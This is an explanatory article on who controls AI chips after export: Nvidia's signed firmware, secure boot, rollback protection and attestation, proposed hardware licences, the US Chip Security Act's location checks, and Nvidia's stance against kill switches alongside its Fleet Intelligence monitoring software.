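# Who can change the rules on AI chips after export: vendors, home states and importing states

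## How AI chips are updated after sale

AI chips are processors built for the large volumes of arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. A few companies, chiefly Nvidia in the US, design most of them, and data centres in many countries buy them. Each chip runs firmware, a low-level program that controls how the chip starts, manages its memory and carries out its work. Firmware can be changed after sale, but on Nvidia's data-centre chips only Nvidia can approve the change, because the hardware rejects any firmware without Nvidia's cryptographic signature. A data centre in Riyadh or Kuala Lumpur that owns its Nvidia chips outright therefore still depends on Nvidia for every new version of their firmware.

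Vendors set things up this way so that they can repair faults in chips they have already sold and keep attackers from installing their own firmware. The same arrangement could let whoever controls the signature change what a chip is allowed to do years after export, which is why governments now argue over it. Here, the vendor is the company that designs the chip and signs its firmware. Its home state is the state whose law can compel it, which for Nvidia is the United States. An importing state is one where chips designed abroad are in use.

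### Firmware, drivers and other software

Operators choose most of the software on an AI server. Applications and AI frameworks run on an operating system, and a driver, a program on the server's main processor, passes their work to the AI chip. Petrie and Aarne (2025) note in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a study of ways to build rule-checking into AI chips, that operators can easily modify or replace this software. Operators cannot do so with signed firmware. Nvidia's release notes for its rack-sized GB200 system follow the same division. They list the driver, the programming toolkit and the operating system as host software, while the firmware for the graphics processing units (GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI) comes in a separate signed bundle.

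In practice, some of the firmware for Nvidia's H100 chip comes inside the driver release. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) found this by tracing how the chip starts up. At start-up the driver passes the chip two signed programs, a small loader and the main program for the GPU System Processor, a controller inside the GPU that handles initialisation and resource management. An operator who installs a new driver, perhaps only because a newer AI framework needs it, will therefore usually install new firmware too. That firmware would also be well placed to enforce a rule, if anyone wrote one into it, because the processor has "full access to everything in the GPU", according to a description quoted by Petrie and Aarne.

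### From the signing key to the running chip

To update a chip, the vendor's engineers first write new firmware and compile it into a file. The vendor then computes a short fingerprint of the file, called a hash, and uses its signing key, a secret number, to turn the hash into a signature. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the signing key signed this exact file. Changing a single bit of the file changes the hash, so the signature no longer matches. Even an operator with the complete source code could not run its own version, because it would lack the signing key.

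The server's operator, not Nvidia, then downloads and installs the file. For servers with B200 chips, Nvidia's *Known Issues* page says that firmware download "is not automatic" and that the operator must fetch the package from a support portal. For the older H100 and H200 servers, Nvidia's *About Firmware Updates* says that the operator runs an update tool, or sends commands through the server's management controller, and then cuts and restores power so that the new version takes effect. Buyers of another manufacturer's servers can get the file from that manufacturer. Dell's *PowerEdge* instructions, for example, explain how to find H100 firmware.

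Firmware updates take planning and some downtime. According to Nvidia's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2*, from July 2026, updating from the March release takes about 85 minutes for the tray with the main processors, if its components update one after another, and about 11 minutes for the tray with the GPUs. The July release contained no fixes for the GPU tray, so an operator concerned only with the GPUs had little reason to hurry. The guide also lists firmware for parts from Intel, Samsung, Broadcom and other suppliers, so an importing state depends on several foreign vendors for a single server, though the GPU firmware comes from Nvidia.

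Skipping releases can cause problems, though usually minor ones. On B200 servers, updating the GPU's start-up firmware from a sufficiently old version to a recent one may fail with a verification error, because the two versions organise their data differently. Nvidia's fix is to install an intermediate version first.

When the chip starts, a check called secure boot lets it run only firmware signed with an accepted key. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, a company white paper (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), states that these two recent generations of Nvidia chips run only firmware that Nvidia has signed, and that hardware prevents any change to the loaded firmware until the next reset. Permanent code in the chip starts first and verifies the next program, which verifies the one after it, so no unsigned program can run at any stage if every check works. Gu and colleagues,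 relying on a forum post by an Nvidia engineer, give the order as an external security controller where the board has one, then the GPU's Foundation Security Processor, then the GPU System Processor, then a further security engine.

Someone with physical access to a chip can defeat secure boot. Petrie and Aarne describe the usual attack, in which the attacker replaces the firmware, then disturbs the chip's voltage at the exact instant it checks the signature, so that the check wrongly passes. Chip designers have defences, such as repeating important steps and comparing the results. An importing state with good laboratories might get past the check on some chips, but doing so for the many thousands in a data centre, and keeping them reliable afterwards, would take much more work.

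A valid signature does not expire by itself, so an attacker could reinstall old, signed firmware to reopen a known security hole. Rollback protection prevents this with a stored version counter. Nvidia's *Ratcheting* page, written for its automotive chips, explains the method. During start-up, the chip compares the firmware's version with a number held in fuses and blocks any version that is too old. The number can only go up.

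Nvidia's limits on returning to older firmware vary across its data-centre products. The contents page of Nvidia's *DGX H100/H200 Firmware Update Guide* lists a procedure for "Forcing a Firmware Downgrade", so some downgrades are possible. However, Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* says that users of its Secure AI features who have moved to release 1.8.0 or later of the H100-generation firmware have no supported way to return to 1.7.1 or earlier. An operator can decline an update, but if it installs one and later discovers an unwelcome restriction, it may be unable to go back.

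Remote attestation can give the operator, or someone at a distance, proof of which firmware a chip is running. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes attestation as a signed measurement of the software loaded at launch, traceable to the manufacturer's root of trust, the component or key on which all later checks rest. According to a reconstruction by Gu and colleagues, each H100 GPU leaves the factory with its own secret key stored in fuses. The chip derives a second key from a fused secret and measurements of its firmware, and uses this second key to sign its report. The report holds 64 records with hashes of firmware and settings, which the verifier compares with the values it expects.

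The verifier gets those expected values from an Nvidia online service. It uses a second Nvidia service to check whether any of the certificates behind the report have been revoked. Attestation can therefore show that a chip runs a version Nvidia recognises, but not what that version does.

### Voluntary and forced updates

Updates made through the steps above are voluntary, because an operator who dislikes an Nvidia update can keep running the chip on the old firmware. A forced update is one the operator must accept to keep using the chip, and it requires more than these steps.

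*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), the first of three reports for the British research agency ARIA, gives the fullest public account of how to force updates. It proposes a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, with two parts. A small "guarantee processor" beside the AI chip would check the data and instructions going in and out against a set of rules, and either report on compliance or enforce the rules. A secure enclosure around both processors would respond to tampering by erasing their secret keys and, optionally, permanently disabling the AI chip. Signed updates could change the rules, and the designers suggest that these updates might need signatures from several states. No such system governs deployed chips today. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures power use, and estimate that a version built into the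 chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years, from the day a manufacturer started work, to displace older hardware in frontier AI development.

One way to force an update is to give firmware an expiry date. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a scheme in which each update has its own lifetime, for example three months, and a clock on the device counts it down. If the operator hasn't installed a newer update by the end, the device locks or, in a milder variant, switches to a restricted mode. Whoever signs the next update can also give it a shorter lifetime. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the first versions might last only a month, so that fixes spread quickly, and that later ones could last longer.

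The alternative is an operating licence, a signed and time-limited permission without which the chip would stop or slow down. The licence is a separate file from the firmware and specifies the lowest firmware version it will accept. In Petrie and Aarne's description, the guarantee processor would block the chip if it had run too long without a fresh licence or if its firmware was older than the licence allowed. An operator could therefore ignore a new update only until its current licence ran out. Shorter licences bring new rules into force sooner but create more work for operators. If the device timed the licence by counting processor cycles instead of reading a secure clock, an operator could leave chips idle and save up permitted use for later.

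Aarne and Petrie also consider making updates voluntary. Owners would attest to the version on their chips, and other states would threaten retaliation against anyone who fell behind. If chips allowed rollback, an owner could attest to the new version and then quietly return to the old one. If chips did not allow rollback, a state could delay installing the update until everyone else had done so, and would then be the only one still able to break the new rules. Voluntary updates are enough when an owner only wants to prove which rules its chips follow, because the attestation includes the version, but they are not enough to bind an owner who would rather not comply.

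Both forced methods work without an internet connection. A licence or an update is a signed file, which a technician can carry into the building on a memory stick. Petrie and Aarne make this point about data centres that keep their chips off outside networks for security. For sites that need frequent renewals, they suggest a data diode, a link that physically lets data flow in but not out.

An importing state that disconnects its chips can block a shutdown command and stop the chips from reporting to the outside, but it still needs the next licence to keep them running. Petrie and colleagues observe in a footnote that refusing to renew a licence is the only reliable form of remote off-switch, because the owner controls what reaches the device and could block a "stop" signal.

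A voluntary update can also make later updates compulsory. Petrie and Aarne think it may be possible to write firmware for existing chips that requires occasional authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator. An operator would have to install this firmware once, by choice or without noticing what it contained. If rollback protection then prevented a return to the older firmware, each renewal would depend on the signer. The lack of an expiry date on current chips should therefore reassure an importing state only if it can also tell what future updates contain.

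### Four powers over a chip abroad

Control over updates and licences can give a vendor four powers: to push new rules to chips, to withhold an update or licence, to single out particular users, and to monitor the chips. A vendor may have some of these powers without the others, and proposals that sound alike often grant different ones.

Pushing a rule means bringing it into force on chips whose operators do not want it. When updates are voluntary, the vendor can only offer them, but it decides what each one contains. If a restriction came in the same file as an urgent security fix, the operator would have to install both or neither, because it cannot sign a version that contains only the fix. Operators of B200 servers already cannot update the GPU firmware alone and must rewrite the firmware of the entire GPU tray, according to Nvidia. If firmware or licences expired, a new rule would reach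 every chip still in operation within one validity period.

If Nvidia stopped supplying firmware to a country, the chips there would keep running. They would gradually become less secure as researchers found flaws, and they might stop working with newer drivers and frameworks, but an operator could plan around this. If the same chips needed a new licence every three months, refusing to issue it would stop or cripple all of them within three months.

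Ordinary firmware is hard to use against a particular customer. The July 2026 archive for Nvidia's H100 and H200 servers is a single file for all owners, and its signature is valid on any of those machines. A customer cut off from the download portal could use a copy from a customer who still had access. Licences can be much more selective. Petrie and colleagues distinguish a common ruleset, which would normally apply to everyone alike, from discretionary mechanisms, which let an authority act against one device or actor. Licences are discretionary because the authority can grant them to one applicant and refuse them to another. Nvidia's GPUs already carry individual keys for attestation, which provide part of what is needed to single out one chip.

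Observation covers what the vendor or its government can learn about a chip in use, such as its firmware version, configuration or location. One common design for location verification measures how long a signal takes to travel between the chip and a computer at a known location, which gives the maximum distance between them. Petrie and colleagues expect these measurements will typically show no more than which country the chip is in. An operator can defeat observation alone by blocking the chip's outgoing signals. This does not work if the chip must prove its location to run, and a computer that can identify the chip could then shut it down by not responding. Petrie and colleagues propose two partial remedies: making the chip's signals anonymous and having chips accept responses from computers in several states.

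### The vendor and its home state

A vendor's government can require it to do things it would not choose to do. Nvidia has a commercial reason not to disable its customers' chips, because a buyer who saw a competitor's data centre shut down this way would hesitate to order more. Its home state, the United States, has other aims, including keeping advanced computing from military rivals, and can pass laws, attach conditions to exports or issue orders that Nvidia must obey. The Chip Security Act, a US bill on location verification, is one attempt to use that authority. Fear of such compulsion was among the reasons China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in 2025. Even if Nvidia gives a sincere assurance about its own intentions, a later Congress or president might require it to act otherwise.

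A government can compel a vendor to use some of the four powers more easily than others. It can have an update or a licence withheld just by forbidding the vendor to supply it, and nobody in the importing state has to cooperate. Pushing a new rule is harder because the vendor's engineers must write and sign working code, and operators abroad must also install it as long as updates remain voluntary. Withholding is therefore the simplest order for a home state that wants to act quickly against chips already abroad, but it would take effect slowly on chips without an expiry date or a licence check.

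## The case for home-state control: US location-verification bills

To enforce rules on chips abroad, a home state first has to know where the chips are, and the United States relies largely on paperwork for this. Exporters of advanced AI chips need a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), and their applications name a destination and a user. If the buyer later resells the servers or moves them across a border, BIS may never find out.

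The Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to show that their chips have not been diverted. Supporters argue that smugglers can easily evade licence terms if nobody checks compliance, and that a reliable check would let the US government approve more exports.

### Smuggling and the offer of more exports

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026: "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia itself had complied with the export rules.

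In March 2026 an indictment accused a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro of diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act a week later. The bill predates that case, and Asianet Newsable traces it to a congressional report on the use of Nvidia chips by DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company.

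An indictment is only an accusation, and Huang's admission was general. Together they show that smuggling exists, but not how many chips it involves. There is no firm count partly because nobody routinely checks where exported chips are, which is the gap the bill addresses.

Supporters see the danger as military. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued that a country exporting AI chips needs confidence that they will not reach the Chinese armed forces, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). Tracking exported chips has support in both parties, and Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, wants every one tagged to show which country it goes to.

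The original bills, the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) and its House counterpart, both open by declaring that better detection of smuggling could allow "increased flexibility in export controls" and "streamlined and larger shipments" to partner countries. Suppose a BIS official suspects that a buyer in Malaysia might pass its chips on to China. Today the official can refuse the licence or take the buyer's word. If BIS could check every few weeks that the chips were still in Malaysia, the official could approve the sale and respond if they disappeared. Malaysia would get more chips in exchange for letting a foreign government know where they were.

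No version of the bill guarantees this exchange. Each would have the Commerce Secretary recommend looser controls for chips with the required safeguards if the Secretary sees a case for it, but none requires anyone to act on the recommendation. The July 2025 draft suggested faster licence processing as a possible reward for stronger safeguards, but the text that the bill's House sponsor offered in June 2026 refers only to "incentives". In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, expects that in the short term the bill would instead increase the number of export licences that BIS denies, although very few additional people and companies would face penalties as a result.

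How much an importing state would gain depends on why Washington now refuses or delays its export licences. Verifying the chips' location directly addresses the fear that they will be diverted, but not concerns about who rents them over the internet.

### How timed signals locate a chip

The bill's later versions allow several ways of checking on chips, including visits by auditors. Timed signals, which the drafters call "ping-based location verification", are the method most relevant to firmware, because the chip itself has to respond.

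The check relies on a "landmark" server in a known place. The server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends back the signature. The server confirms the signature and records how long the exchange took. The chip cannot prepare its answer in advance because the number is random, and another computer cannot answer for it because the key never leaves the chip.

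Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. If t is the round-trip time in milliseconds, the greatest possible distance in kilometres is

d = 200 × t / 2

A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server. If the chip needs at least 1 millisecond to produce a signature, that leaves at most 9 milliseconds for travel, and the limit falls to 900 km.

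The result is an upper limit on the chip's distance, because real signals take longer than the formula assumes. Cables bend around coasts and mountains, and every switch on the route adds delay. A chip only 300 km away might take 10 milliseconds to answer, and the server could then conclude only that it was within 1,000 km. An operator can make a chip look farther away by delaying its replies, but cannot make it look closer than it is. The method can therefore prove that a chip is near a server, but not that it is far away.

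If a landmark server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip over fibre within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within about 1,000 km. That rules out mainland China and the island of Hainan, in China's far south, which is nearly 2,000 km away. A chip there would need about 20 milliseconds to reply. But a 10-millisecond reply cannot show whether the chip is in Singapore, Malaysia or Indonesia, because Kuala Lumpur and Jakarta are also within 1,000 km. China would still be ruled out if a smuggler built a radio link, because radio signals travel through air at about 300 km per millisecond and could cover at most 1,500 km each way in 10 milliseconds.

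The method has much less room for error near a border. Hanoi is about 130 km from China, so a server there would need a reply within about 1.3 milliseconds to rule out a chip on the Chinese side. Signing and switching could use up most of that time. More servers help, because the chip must lie where all their circles overlap, but each server has to be close enough to the chip for its circle to be small.

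Even a perfectly accurate location check would miss much of what worries Congress. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, complaining of reports that Chinese developers use advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Those chips would pass a location check because they are where their licences say they should be. Timing measurements also cannot identify a chip's owner or the work it is doing.

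A chip that doesn't reply might be in China, but it might also be switched off, broken, in storage or in a data centre that keeps its machines off outside networks. And if a smuggler extracted a chip's secret key, a small computer near the landmark server could reply in the chip's place. Timed signals would make smuggling more expensive and give investigators a list of chips to ask about, but someone would still have to check in person.

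### The bill from May 2025 to June 2026

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Senate bill on 8 May 2025. The House bill followed a week later, with the Republican Bill Huizenga as lead sponsor and the Democrat Bill Foster as co-lead, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill. The two texts were nearly identical, but Huizenga and colleagues then revised the House text repeatedly, moving away from a device on every chip and towards a choice of methods.

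| | May 2025 bills | July 2025 draft | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First requirement due | 180 days after enactment | One year | One year, with proposed rules after 270 days |
| What exporters must be able to verify | Location | Location | Whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern" |
| Methods named | None | Audits, company certifications, timed signals, others | The same, alone or combined |
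| First study of further measures | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
| If the Secretary finds further measures appropriate | Must require them | Must require them | May require them |
| Kill switches | Not mentioned | Bill does not direct the Secretary to require them | Bill does not direct the Secretary to require them |

The May 2025 bills would have given importing states the most reason for concern. After the first requirement, the Commerce Secretary would have studied "secondary" mechanisms, including ways to verify a chip's workload and "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. Any that the Secretary judged appropriate would have become mandatory within two years. A vendor that could remotely change how a smuggled chip worked could probably do the same to a lawfully owned one, because the hardware would be the same. The Senate bill would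 also have let the Secretary choose mechanisms to serve any national security or foreign policy objective, which goes well beyond preventing smuggling.

A July draft of the U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* (2025) doubled the time allowed for the first requirement and listed acceptable methods. It also introduced the clause on kill switches and geofencing (stopping a chip from working outside a permitted area). Another clause said the bill did not direct the Secretary to require hardware-based location verification. Vendors could therefore comply through software or firmware changes, or through audits that did not alter the chip.

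The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a substitute text on 26 March 2026. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act* reported a 42 to 0 vote, but Bloomberg Law reported a voice vote. The substitute, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), kept the one-year deadline but no longer required proof of location as such. Exporters would instead need a mechanism that allowed "reliable verification" of whether someone had illegally diverted the chip, "to the maximum extent practicable".

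Huizenga offered another version on 28 June 2026, the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It replaced "to the maximum extent practicable" with "to the extent consistent with" recommendations that the Secretary would send to Congress within 210 days, so the Secretary would largely decide how strict the first rule was. A Secretary who recommended only annual audits could probably satisfy the text without requiring any change to the chips.

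The listed methods would affect American and foreign operators differently. Under the U.S. House amendment, a company headquartered in the United States, or its subsidiary, could attest that all its chips were accounted for if it kept continuous and secure control of them. Other companies could do so only if the Secretary judged them reliable. An American cloud provider in Malaysia might meet the rule with a signed statement, while a Malaysian-owned data centre might have to admit auditors or answer timed signals.

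### Progress in the annual defence bill

Supporters chose to attach the measure to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence policy bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In June 2026 more than 20 security experts, former officials and heads of advocacy organisations asked congressional leaders to include five export-control provisions (FDD Action, *National Security Experts Urge Congress to Include AI Export Control Provisions*, 2026). American Compass later published a letter asking for three bills to be included in the final text.

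By mid-July the manager's amendment to the Senate's defence bill, a package of agreed additions, included the Chip Security Act and two related bills, according to a news report (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Tech*, 2026). The report also noted significant opposition from the technology industry and a vote by Democrats against opening debate on the defence bill, for reasons unrelated to chips. By October the full House had passed its defence bill, but the Senate's had cleared only the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026).

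Scott, the last senior lawmaker whose support was missing, agreed to the three chip bills on 3 December 2026, shortly before opening the hearing with Huang. He had not signalled support before (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the bills in the defence bill (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026), and Congress expected to publish the final text within days. The Chip Security Act was then close to becoming law.

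Faisal describes the agreed measure as a requirement for "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which fits the choice of methods in Huizenga's June amendment, though negotiators may have changed the details. The other two bills would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and tighten controls on chip-making machines. The sales ban comes with provisions on remote access to chips in overseas data centres, which location checks cannot address.

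### Who could change the requirements after export

Under the U.S. House amendment of June 2026, the Commerce Secretary could keep changing the requirements for years without a new vote in Congress. The Secretary would have to consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy, but would not need their agreement. After the first rule, the Secretary would assess possible "enhancements" within two years of enactment and again in each of the three following years. The Secretary could impose new mechanisms within two years of each assessment. If the bill became law in December 2026, the first rule would be due by December 2027, and the Secretary could still impose a new requirement near the end of 2033.

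Other parts of the amendment would let the Secretary change the rules without changing any technology. The Secretary could set different requirements for different regions and parties, so one company could face a stricter check than others in its region. "Destinations of concern" would start with the countries under a US arms embargo, but the Secretary could add any other country. The Secretary would also have to revise the list of covered products regularly so that it covers only data-centre chips.

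Buyers would get about three months' notice of the first rule if the Secretary published the proposed version on day 270 and the final one at the end of the year. For later enhancements, the amendment calls for a report to Congress and public consultation in whatever manner the Secretary considers appropriate. It sets no minimum period between when a new requirement is announced and when it takes effect. Part of the report could be classified, in which case an importing state might see the requirement but not the reasons for it.

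The duty to use a security mechanism would apply when a chip left the United States, moved from one foreign country to another or passed to a new user within the same country. A chip already running in Kuala Lumpur would need no new mechanism as long as its location, user and purpose stayed the same. If its owner sold it in 2029, the rules in force that year would apply. The Secretary could verify the location and ownership of any listed chip "that has been exported" and record its current user, even if the chip had not been moved, transferred or put to a new use.

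A firmware-based mechanism might also reach older chips, because it would be simplest for Nvidia to include it in the firmware release that all owners share. The amendment neither requires nor prevents this.

The amendment neither requires nor forbids remote disablement. It states that nothing in it "may be construed to direct the Secretary" to require mechanisms that hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". But the same list of clauses preserves all the Secretary's other enforcement powers. The definition of a security mechanism is also broad, and the later assessments would examine methods to prevent "unauthorized use". A vendor fighting a kill-switch order in court could cite the clause on kill switches as evidence of congressional intent, and might well win. No provision directly protects an importing state's chips, so the state would have to rely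 on that argument succeeding.

Importing states would have no vote or veto over the rules. The amendment requires the Secretary to consult companies in the supply chain, technical and security experts, academics, and US research centres and federal agencies. It does not require consultation with foreign governments, though they could presumably comment along with the rest of the public. Its closest thing to a concession is that the Secretary would have to explain how the rules apply in countries with data-localisation or privacy laws, which restrict where data may go, and show flexibility where those laws require it. A state that objected to sending chip locations abroad might use this provision to obtain audits instead of timed signals, but the Secretary would still decide.

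The bill would therefore establish only one of the four powers that control over chips can bring, observation, and would apply it selectively. A chip that failed its location check would keep running. The exporter might have to report the failure to BIS, after a reasonable time to investigate or make repairs, and anyone who broke the rules would face existing penalties for export violations. BIS could also refuse the buyer's next licence, which may matter more to a country still building data centres than the chips it already has.

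### Objections and replies

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The objection is partly justified for tracking that uses timed signals. Nobody has run such a system across the world's data centres, and the measurements become unreliable in the border regions where smuggling is easiest.

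The drafters have mostly answered the objection with concessions. Exporters may use audits or attestations, the rule can require only techniques that are feasible when the law takes effect, and the text does not direct the Secretary to require physical hardware changes for location checks. These concessions weaken the check, because an auditor who counts chips once a year will miss any that leave the day after the count.

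Rehman, a blogger who supports the bill's aim and admits having no legal experience, makes this criticism from the opposite side. Rehman argues that "periodic" inspections give a dishonest operator time to move incriminating equipment, so they should be random or come at very short notice, as in nuclear inspections. Rehman also considers the deadlines far too long and suspects that industry pressure extended them. A determined Secretary could write stricter rules and issue them sooner, because "periodic" does not rule out surprise visits and the deadlines are upper limits. Enforcing those rules would take people, however, and CBO expects BIS to need only ten full-time staff for the extra work, at a cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. The tasks it lists are writing rules, processing licences, finding unlicensed exporters and preparing reports. Exporters would presumably have to pay for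 most audits.

Location checks also create security risks. Code that responds to outside signals gives attackers a new target, and a central record of where every advanced chip is and who uses it would be valuable to thieves and foreign intelligence services. The U.S. House amendment requires the Secretary to study whether later mechanisms could introduce new vulnerabilities, and to prioritize confidentiality and cybersecurity when developing them. However, one protection has become slightly weaker. The July 2025 draft stated that it should not be read as a direction to require mechanisms that "undermine" a chip's cybersecurity, while the 2026 text excludes only those that "meaningfully undermine" it. Audits avoid most of the technical risk because they add no code to the chip, but they would still create the central record.

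American companies could also lose sales if foreign buyers turned to chips without such checks. The amendment would let the Secretary waive the requirements, but only after finding that they placed an undue burden on US competitiveness, that they conflicted with national security interests, and that other export powers had failed to deal with the foreign competition. Congress would receive a detailed analysis at least 30 days before the waiver. With so many conditions, the waiver looks like an emergency measure rather than a routine accommodation for importing states.

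Nvidia has unexpectedly strengthened supporters' case that location verification is feasible. Foster told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia's own representatives had said, in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America reports that Foster conceded they never put it in writing, and that Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation. Foster is also a sponsor with an interest in the answer, so his account alone would carry limited weight. But Faisal reports that Nvidia announced on 30 November that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to adopt its own software for tracking processors. After that announcement, the industry can hardly claim that tracking chips abroad is impossible, although software that reports a chip's location for a cooperative customer is easier to build than a check that withstands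 a smuggler.

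## Nvidia's position on kill switches and tracking

Nvidia opposes any mechanism for disabling its chips remotely, but it now requires some foreign customers to report where their chips are. It stated its opposition in August 2025, days after China's internet regulator summoned it over suspected backdoors (hidden means of access or control), and announced the reporting requirement on 30 November 2026. The two positions are compatible, because a chip can report its location without having an off switch. However, Nvidia's monitoring software is now mandatory for these customers, although the company had defended it as optional.

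### The argument against kill switches

Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., set out the company's position in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. Some US policymakers wanted built-in controls to prevent the misuse of exported chips, and some buyers suspected that the chips already had them. Reber responded to both concerns by saying that the chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips*, 2025).

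Reber's main argument is that if one control could disable every chip of a certain type, attackers would need to break only that control. Nvidia's GPUs also run medical scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems, so the damage could spread well beyond AI. Reber prefers "defence in depth", or several layers of protection, so that no single failure brings down the system. He notes that governments and companies worked together to fix Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in ordinary processors, and argues that the law should make companies repair vulnerabilities, not create them.

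Reber also argues that backdoors destroy trust even if nobody uses them. A hospital or foreign government that believed Washington could switch off its computers might buy elsewhere, which would hurt the US economy and, in his view, US security.

Supporters of a kill switch sometimes compare it to the phone feature that lets an owner find or wipe a lost handset. Reber rejects the comparison because the phone's owner controls that feature. He likens a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake after the sale. He accepts monitoring and bug-reporting software if customers know about it and agree to it.

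These arguments are strongest against a secret, permanent hardware switch and weaker against an operating licence that the vendor disclosed in the sales contract. Reber describes a kill switch as a control that works without the user's knowledge and consent, but a buyer who signed such a contract would know about the licence and would arguably have agreed to it. The security argument would still apply, because if chips needed a new licence every three months, an attacker who disabled the issuing office for long enough could stop all of them.

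### The Clipper chip and signed updates

Reber's historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993. The National Security Agency designed it to encrypt telephone calls. Each chip had its own secret key, and two government agencies each held half of a copy, so that investigators with a warrant could obtain both halves and decrypt the calls. This arrangement is called key escrow.

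To make this possible, each call carried a block of data that identified the chip and contained an encrypted copy of the call's key. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that the receiving chip checked this block with only a 16-bit checksum. A caller could try random blocks until one passed, which took about 65,000 attempts on average, and then hold a conversation that the authorities could not decrypt. Few people bought Clipper devices, and the government abandoned the scheme within a few years.

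Reber takes the case as proof that government access weakens security and drives away users. It supports the second claim better than the first. The flaw that Blaze found let callers escape surveillance, but did not let outsiders listen in. For AI chips, that flaw mainly suggests that smugglers would look for ways around a control. The lack of buyers is more relevant, because it came despite the government having announced its access. Disclosing an operating licence might therefore not be enough to make it acceptable abroad.

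The Clipper chip differs from Nvidia's existing signed update channel in three ways. Escrowed keys would have let investigators listen to a call without the caller noticing. A signing key only lets its holder approve firmware, which the operator must then install and can identify through attestation. The escrow agencies would have had to release keys for each new wiretap, whereas a vendor needs its signing key only for new releases and can otherwise keep it offline. The signature check also protects a chip's owner against attackers, while key escrow gave telephone users no benefit.

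Even so, Reber's warning that "Hard-Coded, Single-Point Controls Are Always a Bad Idea" also applies to Nvidia's own signing key. The hardware of Nvidia's data-centre chips accepts only firmware that Nvidia has signed. A thief with the signing key could therefore approve malicious firmware for every chip that accepts that key, whereas a thief with both halves of a Clipper key could listen to only one device. Nvidia takes this risk because it needs to repair chips after sale, as processor makers did when they issued new firmware against Spectre.

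A kill switch would add to the risk because a remote stop command could work on every connected chip without operators doing anything. With voluntary updates, someone who stole the signing key would still have to get operators to install malicious firmware.

### What Fleet Intelligence collects

Fleet Intelligence is the kind of software that Reber said was acceptable. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as an opt-in service to help data centres monitor their GPUs, and it became generally available in May 2026 at no charge. The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server, and the agent sends reports to a cloud service, where Nvidia processes and displays them. The agent is ordinary server software and does not change the chip's firmware, although *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026) calls this "hardware-level"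 tracking.

The agent records each GPU's power use, temperature, clock speed, memory use and errors, according to Nvidia's description of the program (2026). It also monitors the server's processor, disks and network use. Nvidia's manual *Usage* documents a command that shows the driver version, network interfaces and a unique identifier for the machine. The service keeps data for 365 days by default, but the operator can change this, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*.

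Nvidia says the agent collects only data about the machine and its condition, which would exclude the customer's models and files. But that data can still reveal something about the customer's work. If thousands of GPUs ran near full power for two months, an observer might reasonably guess that their operator was training a large model.

The service can also check that a GPU is genuine by running remote attestation once a day or on request. This works on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs but not on Hopper GPUs such as the H100 and H200, for which Nvidia has to rely more on what the operator's server reports.

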